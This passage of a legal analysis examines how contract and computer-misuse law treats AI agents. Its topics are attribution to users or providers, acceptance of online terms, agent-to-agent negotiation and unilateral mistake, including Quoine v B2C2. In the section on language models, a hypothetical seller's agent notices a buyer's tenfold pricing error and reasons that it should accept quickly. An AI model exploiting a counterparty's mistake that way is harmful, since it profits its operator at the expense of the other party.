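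The English High Court came closer to that situation in *Software Solutions Partners v. HMRC* (2007). Software Solutions Partners supplied a system through which insurance brokers could get quotations and arrange policies electronically, without anyone at the insurer considering the individual application. The judge saw no obstacle to a binding contract, because the insurer had held out the software as its automatic means of making contracts. This analysis depended on what the insurer had presented to the outside world, not on who had written the code or whether the insurer knew about each policy. The reasoning resembles apparent authority, under which a principal can be bound by what it led the counterparty to believe. However, the case was a VAT dispute with the tax authority, so the court did not have to test the analysis against an insurer trying to escape a policy.

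In a 2012 case about a flight booking (X ZR 37/12), Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered what an automated message means. A customer booked two seats on an airline's website and entered "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown") as the second passenger's name. The website had warned that customers could not change names after booking. The airline's system confirmed the booking anyway. When the customer later tried to supply a name, the airline refused, and the customer sued for the compensation EU law gives passengers who are denied boarding.

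The customer lost because the court found no contract to carry a second passenger. It held that the meaning of the customer's entry depended on how a human recipient could reasonably have understood it, not on how the airline's computer was likely to process it. A human would have noticed that "still unknown" was not a name. The court readily accepted that the airline could contract through its booking system, so the judgment is little help in deciding whether software's act belongs to its user or its provider. It is more helpful for the towel deal, where only software received the hotel's messages. A German court would probably ask what a reasonable person at the supplier would have understood from them.

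*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is much better known, perhaps because of the airline's defence. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the website with the correct policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

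Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

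In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that Air Canada carelessly gave Moffatt false information and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. People sometimes cite the case as authority that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract, but the tribunal did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a promise, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case is good evidence of how a judge is likely to react to the argument that "the AI did it", but weaker evidence about contracts. It also does not help divide responsibility between a company and the maker of its software, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

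In all four cases the seller used the software, and no seller succeeded in arguing that its output was nobody's act. These courts did not face the question that arises when a hosted agent shops for a buyer, where the act could plausibly be attributed to the provider instead of the user.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, had to decide whether software's act was its user's or its provider's. The case was about hacking, not contracts. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Amazon also relied on a similar Californian statute.

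Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates directly with Amazon.

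Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant's traffic a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. Chesney said there was strong evidence that "Perplexity, through its Comet browser" was accessing customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

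Perplexity appealed, arguing that its users were the ones who accessed Amazon. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon compared this to an arsonist blaming the postman for delivering a mail bomb. Perplexity objected to being told that its users merely carried out its instructions. At the hearing, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

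The appeals court sided with Perplexity and lifted the ban. It held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon, since the Assistant could not be and Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's. The court was also reluctant to read a criminal statute so broadly that people might become criminals for using an AI-assisted browser.

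To reach this result, the court had to distinguish its earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. Ropes & Gray explain that the earlier case focused on authorisation, and that the court had more or less assumed the company was the one accessing Facebook.

The ruling gives limited support to the idea that a user acts through an AI agent. The court was deciding whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a temporary ban, so it made no final finding about liability. It was also interpreting the word "accesses" in a particular statute. It said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, including tort.

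The ruling is also limited because the court relied on Comet's design. Many AI agents run entirely on a provider's servers and contact shops from there, and the court did not decide whether the result would be the same for them. In comments on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users. In his view, a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" would become the legally relevant actor.

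Asking whose computer contacted Amazon's makes some sense in hacking law, because the offence consists of entering a computer, but the same test would work badly for contracts. A hotel that asks an agent to buy towels wants them just as much whether the agent's messages leave from a data centre or from the manager's laptop. Under article 7, the physical route of a message might be some evidence of control, but the question would still be who used the system to make the purchase.

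Treating the user as the actor protected Perplexity under the CFAA, but it may also make Perplexity's customers easier to pursue for breach of contract. In a footnote, the court wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to users who deploy them, not to companies like Perplexity.

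Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depends heavily on how Comet works, so new evidence about its design could change the outcome.

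At about the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse and told its users that access by an unauthorised AI agent breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. A contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails, as in an earlier dispute that Ropes & Gray describe. The analytics company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access, but a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

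### Who is bound in the towel deal

Suppose the agent that accepted the €14,000 offer runs entirely on a provider's servers and dealt with the supplier in the hotel's name.

Under the 2024 Model Law, the acceptance is the hotel's unless a procedure the parties agreed on attributes it to someone else. The manager used the system, but did so for the hotel, so ordinary agency law makes that the hotel's act. Even if no one at the hotel expected the agent to exceed its limit, that alone does not prevent attribution. The same rule attributes the offer to the supplier, which could not have disowned its agent's message if the price had turned out to be too low.

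An American court applying UETA would probably reach the same result by treating the agent as the hotel's tool, and that finding should also satisfy E-SIGN. The argument is a little harder under article 13 of the 1996 Model Law, because it refers to a system programmed by or on behalf of the originator. A judge could still rely on the manager's instructions or on general contract law. *Amazon v. Perplexity* would help neither side much, because this agent lacks the feature of Comet that decided the case.

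So the hotel is the buyer, and the supplier should invoice the hotel. The provider does not owe the price, although the hotel may have a claim against the provider if a defect in the agent caused the overspend.

Small changes to the arrangement could produce a different answer. If the agent had ordered through the provider's own account without mentioning the hotel, the supplier would have good reason to treat the provider as its customer. If a thief had taken over the agent and ordered the towels for delivery to another address, the hotel could argue under article 7 that the thief, not the hotel, was using the system for that purpose. If the hotel and the supplier had agreed that an order above €10,000 would count as the hotel's only with a manager's digital key, an acceptance without the key would not be the hotel's, and the hotel's spending limit would then protect it against the supplier.

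## Which terms an AI agent can accept for its principal

The hotel owes €14,000 for its towels, but the price is only one term of the deal. Suppose the supplier's website links to standard terms that require buyers to have every dispute decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hotel's agent visited the website before negotiating, and nobody at the hotel has seen the terms. The hotel could accept that it bought the towels and still deny that it agreed to arbitration.

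UETA gives little guidance on which terms an agent can accept. Section 14(3), as it appears in the Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts*, leaves the terms of a contract to "the substantive law that applies to that contract". Section 14(2) covers whether a contract exists when a human deals with a program. The human can form one by doing something that they are free to refuse and that they know, or have reason to know, will make the program complete the transaction. A customer who presses a shop's "Place order" button does this. But the customer may know that the button buys a lamp without knowing that it also accepts twenty pages of terms, so a court has to use ordinary contract law to decide the terms.

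### Notice and assent

American courts generally apply a two-part test to online terms. In a 2025 ruling that the National Law Review quotes, a federal court in California required "reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms" and some action by the customer that "unambiguously manifests" assent. The company in that case, LaserAway, met the first requirement because its page was fairly uncluttered and the link was readable, but it failed the second.

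Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) places websites along a spectrum. With "clickwrap", the customer ticks a box or clicks "I agree", and courts often enforce the terms. With "browsewrap", the site's owner links to the terms and treats any use of the site as acceptance. Courts usually enforce those terms only if the customer knew about them or the notice was conspicuous enough that the customer should have known. With "sign-in wrap", which falls between the two, a line near a button such as "Purchase" states that pressing it accepts the linked terms.

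The outcome of a sign-in wrap case can depend on small details of layout. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (2026), a video service put its notice in small grey text below two large red subscription buttons, and a divided appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), another appeals court enforced an arbitration clause but called the question "close". The notice was directly below the button, the link was blue, and someone looking for a mortgage could expect a continuing relationship with terms attached.

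A federal district court in Pennsylvania reached both results in one case, *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026). Three users of a financial app had clicked "Continue" on a 2019 screen that linked to the terms but did not explain which action would count as accepting them. The court held that this click did not bind them. Two of the three later clicked "I agree" below a sentence that mentioned the arbitration clause, and the court put their claims on hold pending arbitration.

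In all these cases a person was looking at a screen. An AI agent that reads a page's underlying text can easily detect a grey link, but one that works from screenshots, like Perplexity's Assistant, might miss small print much as people do.

### Robots that visited websites

Courts first considered software that encountered a website's terms in disputes about robots that copy data. One such case was *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Register.com registered internet domain names and let the public look up who owned them. Verio, which sold web design, used a robot to run many of these searches every day and contacted the new owners as sales leads. Each reply from Register.com came with a notice that prohibited using the data for mass marketing. Verio argued that it had never agreed to this, because the notice arrived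 only with the data.

The court compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside stand who bites into an apple and then sees a sign asking for 50 cents. The visitor may owe nothing for the first apple, but cannot come back every day for free apples just because the sign is only visible on the way out. Verio received the notice daily and admitted that it knew the terms, so it accepted them by continuing to take the data, even without clicking "I agree". The court acknowledged that Verio would have had a much better argument if it had sent only a few sporadic queries.

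The repeated visits bound Verio because people there knew the terms. The ruling also concerned only a preliminary injunction. One of the three judges, Fred Parker, began drafting an opinion in Register.com's favour, then changed his mind and concluded that there might be no contract. He died before the decision, and his colleagues published his draft as an appendix.

In *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services* (2005), a federal district court in California went further. Cairo ran a search engine for local sales, and its robots copied advertisements from Crossmedia's pages. Most of those pages carried a notice that anyone who used the site agreed to its terms, which banned robots and required lawsuits to be filed in Chicago. Cairo's robots could not read the terms or report that they existed. The court still held that Cairo's "repeated and automated use" of the pages could be a basis for imputing knowledge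 of the terms to Cairo, or treating Cairo as if it knew them.

If other courts adopted that reasoning, a company could accept terms that neither its staff nor its software had read. But the court did not need to go that far, because Cairo admitted knowing of the terms since about the end of October 2004, and Crossmedia alleged that the copying continued after that. The judge also marked the order "not for citation" and limited its findings to whether Cairo had sued in the right place.

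In a blog post, *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman criticised the decision for adopting *Register.com* without question. He thought *Register.com* had confused contract with quasi-contract, a doctrine that makes people pay for benefits they would otherwise keep unfairly. In the apple example, quasi-contract could explain why the visitor owes the value of an apple, but not why the visitor would have to arbitrate in Chicago.

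In *Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007), a federal district court in Colorado postponed deciding whether an organization can be bound by terms that no human there knew about. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had copied Suzanne Shell's website about 87 times. The site carried a notice that copying it formed a contract, at a price of $5,000 a page. The Archive asked the court to dismiss Shell's contract claim, partly because no human at the Archive had known about the notice. The judge accepted that the lack of human consent might defeat the claim, but refused to dismiss it before Shell had a chance to gather evidence.

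Ottaviani (2007), in *Can A Spider Enter Into A Binding Contract?*, asked whether the result should depend on a "live" individual having viewed the terms. Under section 14(1) of UETA, the lack of a human reader would not by itself prevent a contract between electronic agents. But that helps Shell only if the crawler's exchange with her website formed a contract. A crawler that only copies a page does much less to show agreement than an agent that clicks a button.

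### When an AI agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to subscribe to a video service. The agent ticks a box confirming that she has read the terms, which include an arbitration clause. She later wants to sue the service over its use of her data. Does the clause bind her?

No American court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 which terms an AI agent can accept for its principal. *Tejon*, *Dahdah* and *Hoover* all involved people who clicked for themselves, and the appeal in *Amazon v. Perplexity* was about hacking law.

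The service would probably argue that the agent's click counts as the user's own act, which would normally bind her just as signing a contract unread would. In *Wilkins v. Cruise* (2026), the Californian appeal court enforced an app's arbitration clause. *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice*, published by the law firm LCW after the ruling, warns that lengthy online terms may bind an organisation even if its representative never reads them. It would also be strange if customers could avoid every arbitration clause by having software shop for them.

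She would reply that she authorised a subscription, not the loss of her right to go to court. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* explains that existing doctrine is hard to apply here because courts developed it for recognisable human acts such as browsing, reviewing and clicking, which an AI agent spreads across different times and interfaces. The user's only act might be an instruction she gave days earlier, before anyone had chosen a video service. The notice was conspicuous to the agent when it clicked, but she may never have seen it.

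The service has the better argument if the agent clicked a clear "I agree" button. She chose to let software complete sign-up forms, and most people know that such forms come with terms. Her argument is stronger if the website used browsewrap, because a human visitor might not have accepted those terms either. The service could answer that an AI agent, unlike Cairo's robots, can read a link at the bottom of the page. But the agent may not have opened the link, and treating every page an agent loads as notice to its user would greatly broaden what counts as notice. Even if the clause is part of the contract, she can still challenge it as unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

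Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by showing the terms to the human. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises merchants to do so before the agent completes the purchase. This suits agents that already ask the human to approve the basket and the total, although the merchant may depend on the agent's provider to display anything more. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) recommends that retailers keep old versions of their pages so they can distinguish what the website displayed from what an AI tool may have summarised.

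### Two agents bargaining in ordinary language

When two agents negotiate by message, there may be no "accept" button, so a court has to find the offer and the acceptance in the text.

Suppose the hotel's agent begins the towel negotiation by asking what 1,000 white bath towels would cost. This is an invitation to the supplier to make an offer. The supplier's agent answers that such towels usually cost between €13 and €16 each, which is only information. The hotel's agent then makes an offer by writing that the hotel will buy 1,000 of a particular model at €12 each.

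The supplier's agent replies that the supplier will sell the towels at €14 each. This counter-offer ends the hotel's offer, so the supplier cannot accept €12 unless the hotel's agent proposes it again. The hotel's agent asks whether the price includes embroidery. The question neither accepts nor rejects the €14 offer, so the offer stays open. The supplier's agent answers that embroidery costs extra, and the hotel's agent accepts the offer by writing that the hotel agrees to 1,000 plain towels at €14 each, a total of €14,000.

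Real messages could be less clear. If the hotel's agent had written that €14 "sounds good" and that it would check delivery dates, a reader might see an acceptance or just a polite reply. Whether it counted as an acceptance would depend on how a reasonable supplier would have read the message in context. The hotel could avoid this dispute by stating at the start that nothing binds it until it issues a numbered purchase order.

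The agents never agreed on a delivery date. Under American sales law, this does not usually prevent a contract, because a court can require delivery within a reasonable time if the parties meant to make a contract and there is a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. But suppose the hotel's agent had insisted that the towels arrive before the hotel reopened, and the supplier's agent had replied that their staff would agree on a date later. The parties would then have knowingly left an important point open, and a court could find that the deal was too uncertain or that the two sides were still negotiating.

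Leaving out the governing law is less dangerous. Courts have rules for choosing a law when the parties have not chosen one, so the omission makes the outcome of a dispute harder to predict but rarely undoes the sale. The sale would be at greater risk if each agent had made its own country's law a condition of the deal, because the last "agreed" might then not match any offer.

If the supplier's €14 offer included a link to its standard terms and a statement that they applied, the hotel probably accepted those terms too, including the arbitration clause. If the link first appeared in a confirmation sent after the acceptance, the terms would not be part of the original contract. American sales law treats such late terms as proposals, which can still become part of a contract between businesses if they do not materially change it and the other side does not object.

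### The Legal Context Protocol

All of this depends on knowing what the agents wrote and which version of the terms they linked to. Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that such records are often missing. If each agent keeps its own record and the two differ, neither is obviously authoritative. Fisher and McCormack also worry that deals between agents do not capture obligations such as warranties and remedies for breach. That seems overstated, since the law supplies many of these when the parties don't state them, and the paper mentions the implied warranties that come with a twenty-dollar purchase.

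McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association, and Fisher heads the company Integra Ledger. In June 2026 their organisations launched the Legal Context Protocol, a free, open standard for publishing terms that AI agents can find and later prove. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the founding contributors. The protocol leaves the terms, the governing law and the method of resolving disputes to the parties.

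A business that adopts the Legal Context Protocol puts a small file at a standard location on its website. A draft of the protocol's *The Standard* requires only one entry in the file, a link to the terms as a downloadable document. The business can add other entries, such as a dispute resolution clause or a requirement that the other side explicitly accept the terms.

It can also add a fingerprint of the document, a string of characters computed from its contents. Changing a single comma produces a different string. In the protocol's draft instructions for one payment system, the seller's request for payment includes the fingerprint. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes the fingerprint itself and compares the two. If they match, it saves a copy of the terms and pays. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its saved copy and check it against the payment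 record.

In *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the association writes that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" but makes it provable. A matching fingerprint would show which document the supplier attached to the towel sale, but not that the hotel had agreed to it. Evidence that the hotel's agent downloaded and checked the terms before paying would still help the supplier considerably. The draft also makes the fingerprint optional. If a supplier published only a link, it could replace the document the next day, and the hotel would again have to argue about whose copy was right.

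Publishing terms in a standard place does not by itself give notice to anyone. For an agent that never looks there, the file is a kind of browsewrap. The protocol's option to require explicit acceptance is closer to clickwrap and would probably be more persuasive in court. The protocol also does not record what the principal allowed the agent to do, which is what payment mandates are for.

### Disclosure under the 2024 Model Law

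Article 9 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting preserves any duty under other law to provide information about the design, operation or use of an automated system, along with the penalties for giving false or incomplete information. The article does not itself require anyone to tell the other party that they are dealing with software or who is behind it.

UNCITRAL considered writing a disclosure duty but decided against it, again to avoid a separate contract law for machines. It left the subject to laws on AI, consumers and personal data. Participants in the drafting said such laws might cover who deployed the system, whether a person is talking to a machine, the system's logs, and malfunctions such as data breaches. They also recognised that a company using another firm's system may not have access to information about how it works. Parties can agree on their own disclosure rules, as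 algorithmic trading platforms already do.

For the towel deal, article 9 therefore adds no duty to reveal that an AI agent was negotiating. A consumer sale may differ, because if national law requires a shop to tell buyers about their cancellation rights before they order, article 10 generally prevents the shop from blaming its software for failing to do so. Neither article settles whether sending the information only to the buyer's AI agent counts as telling the buyer. That depends on how the national law defines the duty. If it requires the shop to inform the consumer personally, the shop would have a good reason to contact the human as well.

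## When an agent makes a deal its principal did not expect

The hotel is the buyer of the towels, and the supplier's terms probably apply to the sale. The hotel's manager can still argue that the deal was a mistake, because nobody at the hotel expected the agent to spend €14,000.

Courts rarely let a party out of a contract because of its own mistake, since the other side has usually relied on the deal. The main exceptions depend on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish if no one on either side read the agents' messages.

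### Unilateral mistake

A unilateral mistake is one that only one party makes. In English law, it undoes a contract only if it concerns a term, such as the price, and the other party knew of it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece, which cut the price to about a third. The buyers accepted. The judge refused to enforce the deal because the buyers must have known from the earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade that the offer was wrong.

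A mistake about anything other than a term does not help the mistaken party, even if the other party notices it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after seeing a sample, thinking they were old oats, and then refused to take them because they were new. The court held that the trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that the trainer believed the oats were old.

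Singapore's contract law comes from English law. Its courts treat a contract as void, meaning it never existed, if one party knew the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. In *Digilandmall.com* (2005), an online shop accidentally priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and its website automatically confirmed orders for more than 1,600 of them. The buyers lost because they knew the price was wrong.

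The Singapore Court of Appeal said in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) that equity, a branch of law that gives judges more discretion, does not require the other party to have actually known of the mistake. The mistaken party can cancel the contract if a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known of it and the other party also behaved unconscionably. English courts probably lack this power.

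American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under section 153, a party can cancel a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption on which it made the contract and the mistake makes the exchange materially worse for it. It must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

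A party cannot use section 153 if it bears the risk of the mistake. Under section 154, it bears that risk if the contract says so, if it went ahead knowing that it had only limited knowledge of the facts, or if a court finds it reasonable to place the risk on that party.

These rules are more generous to a mistaken party than the English ones. A basic assumption need not be a term of the contract, and a party can sometimes cancel even though the other side could not have known about the mistake.

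### The fault at Quoine

All these rules assume that someone on the other side could have noticed the mistake. *Quoine v B2C2* was apparently the first case in which a court applied the law of unilateral mistake to a contract between two programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98% of the exchange's market making, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers always had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter set its prices using those on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was off. Without new orders from Quoine, the exchange's list of open orders gradually emptied over the next six days.

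Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and an individual, Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software monitored such loans by calculating the cost of buying back the ether at current prices. On 19 April the few remaining offers were so expensive that, by this calculation, the two customers could no longer cover their loans, so the software automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.

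The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software would have failed with no orders to read, so Boonen had given it a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. When the list of orders was nearly empty, the software used the fallback, and B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. The exchange's software sold 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

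The trial judge counted seven of these trades, and the majority on appeal counted 13. No human knew of them until the next morning, when Quoine's chief technology officer saw and reversed them. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in the exchange's terms that made filled orders "irreversible". Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this notice had never become part of its agreement with B2C2.

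Quoine's main defence in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) was unilateral mistake. It argued that Pulsar and Tomita had believed they would be trading near the market rate. Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, rejected this defence, and in February 2020 the Court of Appeal also rejected it, by four votes to one.

### The programmer's knowledge

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, who wrote for the majority, doubted that there had been any relevant mistake. Both programs had run exactly as programmed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but that assumption concerned the circumstances of the trades rather than their terms.

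The majority also considered whether B2C2 would have had the necessary knowledge if the mistake had been relevant. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, where they would have noticed the absurd price. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through software without knowing whether they would make a contract or on what terms, and had not bargained for a right to review the result.

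In the majority's view, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, because a deterministic program can only do what its programmer decided. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract forms. If Boonen had learned of the fault on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 would probably have lost.

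The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected to the trial judgment, arguing that nobody can know of a mistake that has not happened yet, so companies could escape the law of mistake by automating. The majority replied that it is enough for a programmer to foresee the kind of mistake and design the program to exploit it, even without foreseeing the particular mistake.

Boonen had not done so. He had reduced the deep price from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened in the market. He thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the price, and he had not considered customers who traded with borrowed ether. Thorley had called the design opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

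### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that the programs had made no mistake about a term, so he based his answer on equity. He thought a court should ask whether every reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error.

Mance thought the answer was obvious because Boonen had given it himself when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6:15 on the morning after the trades. The majority gave the email little weight because he wrote it after the contracts had formed. They also thought it was evidence of his honesty, since someone who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would be unlikely to report it.

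The majority and Mance mainly disagreed about what people accept when they let software trade for them. The majority thought people accept whatever the programs do within their programmed limits. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them should not oblige anyone to honour a deal that every human would recognise as a malfunction. Quoine could have protected itself with a better clause, but Mance pointed out that the same is true in most cases of mistake, and courts grant relief anyway.

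The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, which matters on an exchange where a program may resell its purchases within seconds. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance's solution partly addresses the resale problem, because a judge applying equity can refuse to cancel a deal if cancelling it would harm an innocent third party. His test would also rarely apply to ordinary bad bargains, because a trader who sees a price twice the market rate may suspect a mistake but cannot rule out other explanations.

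Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees with the result but not with the exclusive focus on the programmer. He suggests that courts first ask, as American law does, whether the party using the software had assumed the risk of what it did. This test works well for an exchange whose terms make trades irreversible. It would be less helpful if courts held that a party assumed the risk just by knowing that software can fail, because everyone who uses an AI agent knows that it sometimes makes mistakes.

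### When the software is a language model

The majority repeatedly limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own, but neither court had to consider such a computer.

Suppose the hotel's agent confuses single towels with packs of ten and offers €140,000 for towels worth €14,000. The supplier's agent, which runs on a language model, accepts. It is unclear who the programmer of the supplier's agent is. The model provider's engineers trained the model long before the sale and have never heard of the hotel. The supplier's sales manager told the agent to get good prices but did not write the software. Neither the engineers nor the manager foresaw this offer or anything much like it.

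A court could consider what the sales manager knew, since the majority in *Quoine* also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". If the manager had told the agent to exploit confused buyers, or had seen the offer and let the agent accept it, the hotel would have a good case. Otherwise the supplier would probably keep the money. A company would then be safer knowing less about what its agent was doing, which is close to the result Low and Mik feared.

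Language models also create evidence that B2C2's software did not, because many write out their reasoning before they act. The supplier's agent might have written that the buyer seemed to have confused towels with packs, and that it should accept quickly. If a human sales assistant had noticed the mistake, a court would normally treat the supplier as knowing about it too. Whether the same holds for software depends partly on whether agency law applies to AI agents.

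Mance's approach is easier to apply here, because the court does not have to identify a programmer. Any reasonable towel supplier who read the exchange would see that the price was ten times too high. The court should assume that this reasonable supplier knows only what the real supplier could have seen, such as the messages and the market price. If the court also assumed knowledge of the hotel's private spending limit, every overspend would look like a mistake, and nobody could safely sell to an AI agent. For goods without a market price, such as custom software, even a gross error might be hard to recognise, and the contract would usually stand.

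With that limit, Mance's test seems the better one for AI agents. It is also closer to the objective theory of contract, under which courts already judge messages by how a reasonable recipient would understand them.

### An individual's slip

Legislatures have written special rules for people who make errors when dealing with machines. If a customer orders 1,000 light bulbs, a shop assistant may ask whether the customer meant 10, but a website may process the order without asking.

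Under section 10 of UETA, an individual can undo an error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must notify the other side promptly after learning of the error, must return the goods or follow reasonable instructions for dealing with them, and must not have benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of this rule, but a shop can easily avoid it by showing customers a confirmation page before they pay.

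Another part of section 10 also protects companies. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by doing the same. The hotel and the supplier might have agreed that their systems would repeat the price of any order above €10,000 and wait for a second confirmation. If the supplier's system skipped this step and a garbled price got through, the hotel might not have to pay it.

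If neither rule applies, section 10 leaves the matter to other law, including the law of mistake. Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110* (2002), does the same.

Article 14 of UNCITRAL's 2005 convention covers a similar situation. A person who makes an input error when dealing with another party's automated system can withdraw the mistaken part of the message if the system offered no chance to correct it. The person must report the error as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods. If the person was acting for a company, the company can also use this right. The convention does not cover purchases for personal or household use, so it excludes most online shoppers.

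### When the buyer's own agent makes the error

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that orders 100 self-heating mugs for a user who needs one. If the user had accidentally typed "100" on a shop's website that offered no chance to correct the error, section 10 would clearly apply. It is less clear whether the section applies when the user's agent chose the number.

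The Future of Privacy Forum writes that under UETA, individuals may avoid transactions made by AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* also connects UETA's rules on errors with the unexpected mistakes of language models.

The wording makes this difficult. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, which follows the uniform text, requires the error to be one "made by the individual" in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". The mug buyer's own agent chose the number, not the buyer herself. The official comment also limits section 10 to changes and errors that occur in transmission. If an agent decides to buy 100 mugs and orders 100 mugs, there is no transmission error.

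A lawyer for the buyer could reply that, under the official comment on section 9, a person's acts include those of their electronic agents. If the shop can hold the buyer to her agent's order on that basis, she should be able to treat the agent's error as her own when she wants to cancel. This argument is attractive, and it would be stronger in Nevada, where *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error* omits the words "by the individual", so the error only has to occur in dealing with the other side's electronic agent.

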